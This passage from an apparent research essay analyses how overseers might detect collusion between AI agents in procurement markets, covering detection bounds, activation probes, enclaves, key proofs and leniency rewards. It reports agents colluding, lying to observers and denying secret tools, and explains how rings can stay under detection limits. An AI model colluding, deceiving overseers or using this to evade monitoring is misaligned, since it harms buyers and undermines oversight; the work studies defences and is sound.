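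The probes did little better. Three of the five methods were no better than guessing, and the best scored 0.73. Rose and colleagues are unsure whether the agents colluded deliberately or merely judged the work badly, in which case there was no plan for a probe to find.

More rounds could make weak evidence stronger, but repeated testing also creates false alarms. A test with a 1% false-positive rate has about a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 independent rounds. Rose and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, though they haven't yet tried it in practice. The overseer starts with *W*₀ = 1 and multiplies it in each round by a number *eₜ* that measures the new evidence:

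*Wₜ* = *Wₜ*₋₁ · *eₜ*.

The overseer must choose the measure so that *eₜ* averages no more than 1 when the agents are honest, whatever happened in earlier rounds. For honest agents, the chance that *W* ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% or less, the overseer waits until *W* reaches 100. If collusion raised *W* by 10% per round, this would take 49 rounds. A marketplace could run the same test on bids if it knew how honest suppliers bid.

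### What still works when the talk moves into an enclave

| Method | What the overseer needs | If the agents use an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | The private messages | The overseer sees only public messages |
| Asking the agents | Honest answers, or a record to check them against | The enclave can hide the record |
| Activation probes | Access to each agent's model | Possible only if the owners or model providers cooperate |
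| Comparing actions and rewards | The actions, and a baseline for honest conduct | Still possible |

An enclave hinders reading messages more than the other detection methods. In the simulated auctions, o3 could identify price-fixing because it had the sellers' messages. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, but an overseer can't audit a channel inside an enclave. They got a similar result by checking agents' claims against shared records, which an overseer can still do. But this works only against colluders who deceive other agents about facts, and A, B and C don't need to tell D, E or F anything.

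An overseer also can't rely on asking the agents. Three of the four newer models sometimes lied to the observer who couldn't check the record, and an overseer who asks A's agent about a sealed deal is in the same position.

Activation probes need access to the model while it runs. Rose and colleagues point out that a company has this access to its own agents, and that providers can probe the models they rent out. If A, B and C rented from one provider, that provider could score all three without asking them. If they ran their own models, each owner would have to cooperate, and owners who had organised the ring would have no reason to. The model might also run in an enclave, where even the host can't read its activations. The owner, if willing, could build a probe into the sealed program and use attestation to prove it was there.

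Even full access to A's language model might not reveal the deal, because a small program in the enclave chooses the supplier ring's bids. If the model only receives the instruction to bid $92,000 and submits that bid, its activations may contain no information about the deal.

The agents' actions remain visible, and collusion can change them substantially. When Zeng and Rudzicz gave small open-weight models a private channel in the game Liar's Bar, the colluders' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About three-quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The other players could see when a colluder didn't make a challenge, even without reading the messages.

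Zeng and Rudzicz could recognise the change because they had games played without the secret tools for comparison. Nakamura and colleagues had a formula for every agent's reward. Neither is available in a marketplace. Comparing the ring with the other suppliers, as the coalition advantage does, is not enough, because weaker competition also helps D, E and F. The buyer bears the loss, and measuring it requires a competitive baseline.

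An enclave would also change how the agents behave, because it can enforce their plan. Nothing in these experiments held the agents to their promises, which is one reason a plan could remain "collusion on paper". With sealed collusion, the bids might therefore follow a more regular pattern than in these experiments, unless the program in the enclave deliberately varies them.

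## The limits of any test based on visible behaviour

A program that deliberately varies a bidding ring's bids can make the ring much harder to recognise, and some human cartels already adjust their bids when they learn how a screen works. Probability theory implies that if collusive behaviour is close enough to honest behaviour, no detector that sees only behaviour can do much better than guessing. But a deal that raises prices has to change the results, and an overseer can detect the change after enough contracts if they know what honest results look like, which overseers of AI agent markets rarely do.

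### A ceiling on detection

In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (August 2026), Mohamed Chahine Ghanem proposed a detector for collusion between agents with different owners. The overseer can't look inside the models and sees only messages, timing and tool calls (the agents' requests to other software). The detector looks for a statistical link between what the agents do and who later wins, and tests whether the pattern would look the same if the agents' identities were shuffled. It also looks for unusual wording, suspicious timing and odd sequences of tool calls. A statistical model combines these five signs into one score, and the overseer sets the alarm threshold using groups known to be honest.

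Ghanem has not yet measured how well the detector works. The proposal does, however, use standard theory to derive a limit on every detector with the same view. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an honest group produces the record *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that a colluding group does. The relative entropy between them measures how different the two kinds of behaviour are:

*ε* = Σ *P*(*x*) · ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

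Any detector amounts to a list of records that trigger the alarm. Honest groups produce a record on the list with probability *α*, the false-positive rate. The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any such list, so colluding groups trigger the alarm with probability at most *α* plus this distance. Pinsker's inequality, a textbook result, puts the distance at no more than √(*ε*/2). Therefore

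true-positive rate ≤ *α* + √(*ε*/2).

If *ε* is 0.005, the square root is 0.05. A test with a 1% false-positive rate then catches at most 6% of colluding groups, however it is designed. An *ε* of 0.005 is roughly the difference between a coin that lands heads half the time and one that lands heads 55% of the time.

The limit applies to the overseer's whole record. If each contract has an *ε* of 0.005 and the contracts are independent, 100 contracts add up to 0.5, and the ceiling rises from 6% to 51%. To stay within 5 points of chance over all 100, the ring would have to cut *ε* to 0.00005 per contract, which is about the deviation of a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time. With a hundred times as many contracts, the ring must therefore make its deviation in each one about ten times smaller.

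Communication engineers call a similar result the square-root law. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) explains that someone who hides messages in a noisy channel can usually send a number of bits that grows only with the square root of the number of times they use the channel. The ring's profit would follow the same pattern. If competitive winning bids have a standard deviation of $8,000, as in the earlier example, and the ring keeps its total overcharge within one standard error of zero, it could take $80,000 over 100 contracts but only $160,000 over 400.

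An overseer that sees only part of the record has a lower maximum accuracy. If it sees a random fraction *ρ* of the colluders' messages, and each message adds separate evidence, Ghanem replaces *ε* in the formula with *ρ* · *ε*. Seeing a quarter of the messages would then halve the maximum margin over chance, from 5 points to 2.5.

This rule depends heavily on the messages being independent. Ghanem expects the rule to overstate what the overseer learns when messages are positively correlated, but it can also understate what the overseer learns. If every message repeats the same clue, one message reveals as much as all of them. But an overseer who sees only supplier A's bids can learn nothing about whether A takes turns with B and C.

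When colluders communicate in public, hiding more information in their messages generally makes the messages look less natural. They may need to hide very little, since Ghanem puts the typical requirement at one to three bits per round, enough to name the next winner. The ring of A, B and C doesn't need to hide anything in public messages, because it coordinates inside the enclave, but it still has to place bids that earn it money.

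### The trace that profit leaves

Ghanem doesn't calculate the smallest trace a profitable deal must leave. The following argument is an inference from basic probability, not a published result about collusion.

Suppose each contract's result is worth between 0 and *B*, and the deal raises the average by *G*. In the supplier auction, the result is the winning price, *B* is the $100,000 ceiling and *G* is the $2,000 overcharge. If the deal changed the price of only 1% of contracts, it could raise the average by at most $1,000, even if each of those prices jumped from zero to the ceiling. To raise the average by $2,000, it has to change at least 2% of them. In general,

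total variation distance ≥ *G*/*B*.

The formal proof uses the fact that the average price is the sum, over all levels from 0 to *B*, of the chance that the price is above that level. If the deal raised this chance by less than *G*/*B* at every level, the average would rise by less than *G*. So winning bids must exceed at least one price level at least 2 percentage points more often with the ring than without it.

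The guaranteed trace is larger if honest prices stay within a narrower range. If every winning bid, with or without the ring, falls between $70,000 and $100,000, then *B* is $30,000 and the distance is at least 0.067.

The number of contracts an overseer needs depends on what form the 2% takes. The easiest case is a result that never occurs under competition but occurs in 2% of contracts under the deal. The overseer only has to see that result once, which takes 50 contracts on average. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give a similar example, with one coin that never lands heads and another that occasionally does.

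Collusion is hard to detect when the deal makes a common result only slightly more common. For example, a deal might raise the share of contracts priced above $85,000 from 50% to 52%. After 50 contracts, the standard error of this share is about 7 percentage points, much larger than the 2-point difference. After 2,500 contracts, the standard error is 1 point, so the difference is twice as large as the error.

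These cases mark the ends of the general range. If the two distributions are known exactly, the number of independent contracts needed is between the order of 1/0.02, or 50, and the order of 1/0.02², or 2,500. The exact position depends on the Hellinger divergence,

*H*² = Σ (√*P*(*x*) − √*Q*(*x*))²,

which gives extra weight to results that are rare under one distribution and common under the other. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, state that the number needed is proportional to 1/*H*², apart from a constant factor, and that *H*² always lies between the square of the total variation distance and twice that distance.

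Suppose the ring's prices follow a bell curve with the $8,000 standard deviation and the deal adds $2,000 to each price. A test of the average price with a 1% false-positive rate would have an 80% chance of detecting the ring after about 160 contracts. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, the test would need about 250 contracts for the same chance.

These numbers hold only if the contracts are independent. If the price of steel raises ten bids in a row, the overseer learns much less from those ten contracts than from ten unrelated ones. The overseer must also be able to see the results in which the profit appears. If the ring keeps prices the same but delivers worse work, a price test will not detect the collusion.

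### When nobody knows the competitive baseline

The calculation above also assumes that the overseer knows what the average price would be without a ring. Suppose the overseer's estimate could be off by up to $1,000 in either direction, which is only about 1.2% of a typical winning bid of $85,000. An honest market with a competitive average $1,000 above the estimate would then have the same average price as a market with a competitive average $1,000 below it and a ring that overcharges by $2,000. With more contracts, the overseer could measure that average price more precisely but still couldn't tell which kind of market produced it.

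Radio engineers have studied the same problem. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, showed that a small uncertainty about the background noise creates a wall, a signal strength below which a detector can't work reliably however long it listens. *BCI-Walls* (2022), which applies the idea to brain recordings, gives the formula. If the noise power could be up to *ρ* times higher or lower than the estimate, the detector fails when the ratio of signal to noise is below

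*ρ* − 1/*ρ*.

With an uncertainty of 5%, the signal has to be about a tenth as strong as the noise.

The square-root law also fails when the watcher is uncertain about the channel. ZivariFard and colleagues list this uncertainty among the conditions that let a sender hide messages at a steady rate. The supplier ring could similarly add a steady overcharge to every contract indefinitely, as long as the overcharge stayed within the overseer's margin of error.

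Vallinayagam and colleagues study the general case, in which both the honest and the collusive distributions may differ somewhat from what the overseer expects. If the total variation distance between the two is 0.02 and each could be off by 0.01, some distributions could be either honest or collusive, so no test can reliably tell the two apart. If the error is at most a quarter of the distance, or 0.005, a test needs on the order of 50 to 2,500 contracts. Within that range, a tiny change in the allowed error can greatly change the number of contracts needed.

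Underestimating the error in the data can be worse than having too little data. In one example, a rare result would occur only under one hypothesis, say collusion, if there were no disturbances, so the test counts it as evidence of collusion. But disturbances in the honest data produce the same result slightly more often than the test allows for. Each occurrence adds a little to the case against the honest group, and as the data accumulate, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100%.

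Economists often take the competitive baseline from theory. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) argues that tests produce too many false positives when they assume perfect equilibrium behaviour. Language models don't seem to behave much like the theory either. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment in which human traders quickly found the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand. They replaced the humans with 11 buying and 11 selling agents that were told to maximise profit and saw the market's history of offers. They ran each five-round market ten times with each model.

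| Traders | Average price in the final round | Difference from the $2.00 equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in 1962 | $2.03 | +1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | +6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | +12% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | −9% |

The ring's overcharge is about 2.4% of a typical winning bid, smaller than any of the differences for the language models. Struski and colleagues conclude that high prices are harder to attribute to collusion than standard economic reasoning suggests. Five rounds may be too few for the agents to settle, and the supplier auction has different rules, so these percentages don't apply directly to it.

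The baseline also changes with the make-up of the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents that valued future profits raised prices by 36% when there were three of them, 11% when there were four and 3% when there were five. If one honest supplier left such a market, prices could jump without any new deal. Mixing in Q-learning agents stopped the coordination, so a supplier that replaces its agent's model might move prices more than the ring does.

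Measurements from real markets would help, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market. Past prices are also unreliable if the ring was already active when the overseer collected them. And if the overseer keeps updating its baseline, a ring that raises prices by $20 per contract may raise the baseline too.

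An overseer may still know something about the size of its own error. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (Biao He, Shihao Yan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the usual results assume the worst case for the watcher, and change considerably once the distribution of the uncertainty is taken into account. Suppose the error in the competitive average follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000. With a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of catching the ring after 160 contracts falls from 80% to about 26%. With unlimited contracts it rises only to about 37%, so collecting more of the same data soon adds little.

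A marketplace could test for collusion without an outside baseline by withholding its signed results after a random half of the rounds and comparing prices between the two halves. The ring's program may need those results to enforce the deal. Changes in steel prices or language models would affect both halves equally. Even if withholding the results completely removed the overcharge, this test would need about 640 contracts, four times as many as with a known baseline. It would fail against a ring whose enclave submits the bids directly. Ghanem also suggests that an overseer could detect more by disturbing the agents, for example by changing their timing, than by only watching them.

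### How many alarms are real

As the earlier example of 1,000 markets showed, most alarms can be false when collusion is rare. In general, if *π* is the share of groups that collude, *t* the true-positive rate and *α* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*π* · *t* / (*π* · *t* + (1 − *π*) · *α*).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 groups collude, or 1%. The table shows what different tests would find.

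| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Colluding groups flagged | Honest groups flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 80% | 4% | 80 | 396 | 17% |
| 5% | 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value makes most alarms real, but usually lowers the true-positive rate too. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, measured this trade-off on simulated committees of language-model agents, some of which had secret instructions to push a particular option. Their best activation probe caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate and 70% at 0.1%.

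However, that probe mostly detected the secret instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The probe separated them from colluders perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input. Another probe, trained on whether agents chose to join, caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate and only 24% at 0.1%.

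Public behaviour was much less useful for detecting collusion. The researchers labelled which option each agent argued for in every round and built the strongest detector they could from those labels. Before the vote, it caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate (last row of the table). In 57% of attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the chosen option. The same kind of detector caught 36% in a second task, reviewing computer code, so the result depends heavily on the setting.

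The stated false-positive rate may also be wrong in a new setting. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the first probe from committees to code review without resetting its threshold, a nominal rate of 1% became 2.5%. Moving it from code review to committees raised the rate to 4%, which would reduce the share of alarms that are real from 45% to 17% in the example. The overseer can reset the threshold if it can find groups in the new setting that it knows to be honest.

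To be reasonably sure that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the overseer needs to test about 3,000 honest groups without a single false alarm. Few marketplaces could vouch for the honesty of that many groups.

### Combining weak signs

Several weak signs can make a strong case if they are independent. A sign's likelihood ratio is its true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. For independent signs, the overseer multiplies the ratios:

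odds after the signs = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3.

Suppose each sign appears in 50% of colluding groups and 5% of honest ones, a ratio of 10. If 1% of groups collude, the odds start at 1 to 99. A group with one sign has about a 9% chance of colluding. Two signs raise the chance to 50%, and three to 91%.

Only one ring in eight would show all three signs, so an overseer that required all three would miss most rings. If it flagged any group with at least two, it would catch half the rings and flag about 0.7% of honest groups, and roughly 41% of its alarms would be real. If it checked for only one sign, it would also catch half the rings, but only 9% of its alarms would be real.

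The calculation fails when one innocent cause, which could be a shared language model, produces several signs at once. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city. With no reward for matching, two copies of the same model were much more likely to give the same answer than two people were, and this held for every model. Even when the researchers rewarded different answers, two copies gave the same one 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people.

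Three honest suppliers that use the same model might therefore make similar bids, respond at the same moments and word their messages alike. If this happened in 1% of honest groups, while each sign still appeared in 5% of them overall, the likelihood ratio for all three signs together would fall from 1,000 to about 12.5. The chance that a group showing all three is a ring would fall from 91% to about 11%.

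A hiring example from Ballestero and colleagues shows the value of separate sources. Two firms use AI to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one firm's AI reads CVs and the other's reads cover letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both read the same documents, their errors coincide and the share falls to 69%.

An overseer should prefer signs of collusion that have different innocent explanations. Agents that share a model can submit similar bids and respond simultaneously, while agents that share a service provider can have a common source of funds and connect to the same enclave. One sign from each pair is therefore more informative than two from the same pair. Even this precaution fails if a single company supplies several honest competitors with the agent, the wallet and the enclave.

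Combining signs forces the ring to disguise all of them at once, but it also can't lift a test above the ceiling, because *ε* already covers everything in the record. Ghanem concludes that if the ring manages to disguise every sign, the overseer needs additional evidence and won't gain much from a better way of combining what it has.

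## Proofs of unrestricted keys and rewards for informers

An overseer who finds no useful traces can try to get evidence from the suppliers instead. A marketplace can make suppliers prove that their keys are unrestricted before they bid, and a competition authority can reward a member of a ring for confessing. Cryptographers designed the key proofs to stop people from selling votes, and governments designed the rewards for human cartels, so neither fits suppliers A, B and C exactly.

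### How a complete-knowledge proof works

An ordinary proof of knowledge shows that its maker can use a secret key, without revealing the key. An enclave that holds A's bidding key can produce such a proof even if A has never seen the key. Kelkar and colleagues proposed the complete-knowledge proof in 2024 to rule this out. It shows that someone holds the key outright, so no program can restrict its use.

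The idea builds on a standard type of proof. The prover, whose key is *x*, picks a secret random number *r*, receives a challenge *c* and answers

*s* = *r* + *c* · *x*.

A single answer reveals nothing about the key *x*, because *r* hides it, but two answers with the same *r* reveal *x*. If *x* is 7 and *r* is 20, the challenges 3 and 5 produce the answers 20 + 3 × 7 = 41 and 20 + 5 × 7 = 55. Anyone who sees both can calculate (55 − 41) / (5 − 3) = 7. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits, but the principle is the same.

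To make a complete-knowledge proof, the prover tries many challenges and hashes its answer to each until one hash meets a rare condition, such as starting with a long row of zeros. The search takes so many hashes that the prover needs special hardware, and the designers suggested outdated Bitcoin mining machines. This hardware receives the answers unencrypted, so whoever runs it can calculate the key from two of them. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) explains that the method assumes an enclave can compute only a fraction of the hashes itself.

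Suppose the marketplace requires 100 trillion hashes within a minute. A mining machine that computes 10 trillion a second needs ten seconds. An enclave that computes 100 million a second would finish only 0.006% of the work in time, so a ring would need nearly 17,000 such enclaves to meet the deadline.

A supplier has to give this proof only once for each key. *Liquefaction* points out that after someone has held a key in the clear, nobody can ever prove that an enclave has sole control of it, because another copy might exist. If A later moved the key into the ring's program, B and C would have to worry that A had kept a copy and could still bid out of turn.

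Kelkar and colleagues also proposed a version that uses an enclave instead of a mining machine. The enclave attests that its program gives the owner unrestricted access to the key. *Liquefaction* describes a phone-based proof that takes about 1.5 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. That would cost roughly $4.75 at the rate Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give for their own contract in *Breaking the Secret*.

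Miers, Naor and Juels, in *Bribery-Resistant Voting Schemes for Smart Contracts*, had already suggested using enclaves to certify voting keys in this way. A forum user replied that a briber could lock the voter's enclave inside a programmable vault that allowed only the votes the briber wanted. The team accepted that *n* + 1 layers of trusted hardware can always defeat *n* layers, but expected one layer to be the practical limit for the foreseeable future.

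D'Antona and colleagues want to let people make the proof on ordinary computers. In their design the hashes have to be computed one after another, so dividing them among many machines doesn't save time. This works best against owners who split a key between several computers, which have to exchange messages for each step. If an exchange took a thousandth of a second, a million hashes would take about 17 minutes, while a single computer could finish in about a second. An enclave doesn't face this delay, so D'Antona and colleagues also propose a version that needs a lot of memory. That would probably hinder Intel's older enclaves for personal computers more than its server enclaves, which have far more protected memory.

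### The CAPTCHA scheme against Dark DAOs

In *Human-Extractable ZK Proofs of Knowledge*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a defence against Dark DAOs that needs no special hardware. The prover has to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software, while proving knowledge of the key.

The scheme draws on an idea in *Cryptography Using Captcha Puzzles*, by Kumarasubramanian, Ostrovsky and colleagues. A machine that can't solve a puzzle has to show it to a person, and its choice of puzzle can reveal a secret. In a simplified version, the verifier prepares one puzzle that stands for 0 and another that stands for 1. The prover obtains the puzzle that matches its secret bit and commits to the solution, without the verifier learning which puzzle it took. Anyone who watches the prover ask for help with the puzzle learns the bit.

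An enclave that held a seller's voting key would therefore expose the key to whoever solved its puzzles. A seller who solved them could vote freely, leaving the buyer with no guarantee. A buyer who solved them could take the seller's tokens. Yin and colleagues conclude that this risk would deter people from selling votes.

If a proof used the simplified method for every bit of a 256-bit key, humans would have to solve 256 puzzles, which would take about 43 minutes at ten seconds each. A practical protocol would have to use fewer puzzles.

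A more serious problem is that the scheme assumes machines can't solve the puzzles. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that leading language models have little trouble with CAPTCHAs based on text or images, and *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) calls existing defences "merely speed bumps" for AI agents. An enclave that ran a capable vision model could solve the puzzles without showing them to anyone, and the key would stay hidden. Both papers describe attempts to find harder puzzles, but the scheme would fail again as soon as models learned to solve those.

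### What a key proof would change for the ring

Complete-knowledge proofs would take away the ring's simplest method of control. If A, B and C had to prove that they held their bidding keys outright, the program could no longer stop a member from bidding out of turn. It could still take the member's $30,000 deposit, because the deposit account has its own key, which the marketplace never sees and so the proof doesn't cover. The requirement would at least force the ring to put money at risk, which might leave payment records for an investigator to find.

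The proof also doesn't establish who holds the key. B and C could give their keys to A, who could then pass the test for all three. They would have to trust A, though, and they wanted an enclave because they didn't trust each other.

Many honest agents would be unable to prove that their keys are unrestricted. A company may keep its agent's key in an enclave to prevent the host or a dishonest employee from stealing it, or to enforce a spending limit even if a malicious message tricks the agent. Block builders that use Flashtestations couldn't give the proof because the keys they create never leave the enclave.

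A company could keep a backup of the key in a safe and use it to make the proof. The agent would still run under the enclave's restrictions, which the owner could override. But someone could steal the backup, which is the risk the company was trying to avoid.

### Other conditions a marketplace could set

A marketplace could ask for other evidence before it lets an agent bid. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), a survey of how measures against human cartels might be adapted to AI, includes several options.

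| Condition | What it adds | How a ring could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved bidding code | Proof of which program submitted the bid | Calculate the program's inputs in another enclave |
| Logs of messages, tool calls and memory | A record that investigators can search later | Let the owner's other software contact the enclave |
| A list of enclave connections | A chance to spot competitors that use the same enclave | Leave one out, or connect through an intermediary |
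| A signed statement that the supplier bid independently | A named person who can be punished for lying | Lie |

The signed statement is the easiest to evade but may be the most useful. Public buyers already use such statements, called certificates of independent bid determination. Idowu and colleagues note that the certificates don't prevent competitors from communicating but do make prosecution easier, because a false statement is itself an offence. A version for AI agents could require the supplier to state whether any program outside its control, or shared with a competitor, influenced its bids. An investigator who later found such a program would not have to prove that it raised prices to show that the supplier had lied.

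Penalties should also apply to the agent's owner. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer can replace a banned agent with a slightly altered copy at almost no cost. A ban on the company is harder to avoid. The World Bank, for example, barred one construction firm from its projects for four and a half years for collusion and corruption.

A marketplace can also make it hard for the ring to check who has cheated. Miers and colleagues designed a voting system in which people can submit any number of fake votes along with one real vote. Only the election authority can tell them apart, so a voter can't prove to a briber which vote counted. A marketplace could similarly keep the winners' names secret and refuse to issue signed receipts for bids. If C lost on its turn to win, the program couldn't determine whether A had undercut C or honest supplier D had offered a better price, so it couldn't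 safely take anyone's deposit.

Combined with key proofs, this would weaken both of the ring's methods of enforcement. But the members might still see who delivers the goods, or let the enclave log in to their marketplace accounts and read their bids there. Secret results also make it harder for the public to notice corruption by the buyer.

### Rewards for confessing

Leniency programmes offer immunity or a reduced fine to cartel members that confess, and the first to confess gets the largest reward. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. Idowu and colleagues report that MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Other members received smaller reductions that depended on how early and how fully they cooperated.

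Some governments also pay individual informers. Research cited by Idowu and colleagues suggests, based on American experience in financial regulation, that paying informers a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips. This evidence doesn't show how many cartels leniency breaks up, because nobody can count the cartels in which no one confessed. Members might also confess when their cartel was about to collapse anyway.

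For a member of the supplier ring, confessing means giving up future profit and probably the deposit. Let *G* be the profit it still expects from the ring, *D* its deposit, *F* the fine it would face if caught and *R* the reward for informing. If informers get immunity, confessing pays roughly when the chance of getting caught is above

(*G* + *D* − *R*) / *F*.

With an expected profit of $66,700, a $30,000 deposit, a $1 million fine and no reward, the threshold is about 10%. A $50,000 reward lowers it to about 5%. The ring can raise the deposit in response. With a $130,000 deposit and no reward, the threshold is about 20%.

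Liu and colleagues call this response an anti-report attack. They designed a reward system for groups of robots and other physical agents, in which every agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports collusion receives a reward from these deposits, and the system penalises the colluders. Informers must also stake money, which they lose if their report is false. In simulations and tests with physical machines, the system performed about as well as a group with no collusion, and its smart contract cost about 30 cents to run.

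The informer signs the report with a ring signature, which proves cryptographically that someone in a group signed but not who. This offers little protection in a group of three colluders, because if A reports the supplier ring, B knows that the informer must be A or C. The colluders could also set the program to destroy all three deposits if an authority announces a case, without needing to identify the informer.

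*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* describes a method that doesn't require anyone to report collusion. Under a rule Banerjee proposed in 2023, an authority promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. In theory, sellers then rush to cut prices first, and the authority never has to pay. To work on A, B and C, the promise would also have to cover the forfeited deposit. The authority would then need proof that the deposit existed, and a ring might fake a forfeit to collect the money.

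Any scheme that pays for information is open to abuse. Agents could falsely accuse competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. Idowu and colleagues also point out that an agent that has learned to keep prices high through trial and error may have no concept of collusion, and so nothing to report.

### What an informer can prove

A member of a human cartel can hand over emails or notes, but members of a cartel run through an enclave may have much less evidence to give. The program may send A's agent only its bid for the next round, and it can authenticate this instruction with a designated-verifier proof, which convinces only the intended recipient.

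A regulator can't rely on such a proof, because A could have forged it with its own key. If A tried to rule out forgery by locking that key in an enclave, the ring could first demand a complete-knowledge proof, the countermeasure described in *Liquefaction*. That proof would stop an enclave from controlling A's bids, but it would also make A a less credible witness.

A's owner could still hand over some evidence that others can check, namely the attestation quote and the source code. Unless someone forged the quote, the two together prove that a program with these bidding rules ran in a genuine enclave. They don't identify B or C, so the authority would need bank records or testimony to do that.

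People set up the ring, so they can testify about it. The three owners discussed the program, read its code and paid the deposits, and their employees may have helped. A's owner could describe all this in return for immunity. An authority with the necessary powers could also order B's and C's owners to answer questions under oath and explain what their deposits were for.

An informer who stays in the ring can produce stronger evidence. If the program tells every member whose turn it is to win, A's owner could tell the authority before each round which of the three will bid lowest. If each were equally likely to bid lowest, the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row would be about 1 in 59,000. The authority would have recorded each prediction before the bids arrived, so it wouldn't matter that A could have forged the program's messages. A cautious ring would tell each member only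 about its own turns. A could then predict only the rounds in which it bid low itself, which is much weaker evidence.

If the agents made the deal without their owners' knowledge, there may be no human witness. An owner who discovered it could give the authority the agent's logs and let it watch the agent's future instructions. Asking the agent may not help, since some models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested denied accepting secret tools.

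### The cost to honest firms

These measures differ greatly in how much privacy honest suppliers lose. A truthful statement of independence reveals almost nothing, and a leniency programme requires no disclosure from firms that haven't colluded. A list of enclave connections could reveal a firm's customers and unreleased products, and full logs could reveal its costs and bidding strategy. Competitors who obtained that information could use it to collude. The European Commission once required container shipping companies to stop announcing planned price rises because it feared the announcements helped them coordinate.

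Requiring suppliers to hold keys in the clear also raises the risk of theft. Suppose a stolen key would cost a supplier $500,000, and keeping an unprotected copy adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of theft. The requirement then costs each supplier an average of $5,000 a year, or $30,000 for all six. If 2% of markets contain a ring that overcharges by $200,000 a year, the expected loss to collusion is $4,000 per market per year. Even if the proofs stopped every ring, requiring them in every market would cost far more than it saved.

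The result is different when a ring is already suspected. If bidding screens had raised the chance of a ring to 50%, the expected overcharge would be $100,000. A marketplace could therefore ask everyone for a signed statement and reserve key proofs and confidential log inspections for groups of suppliers whose bids look suspicious.
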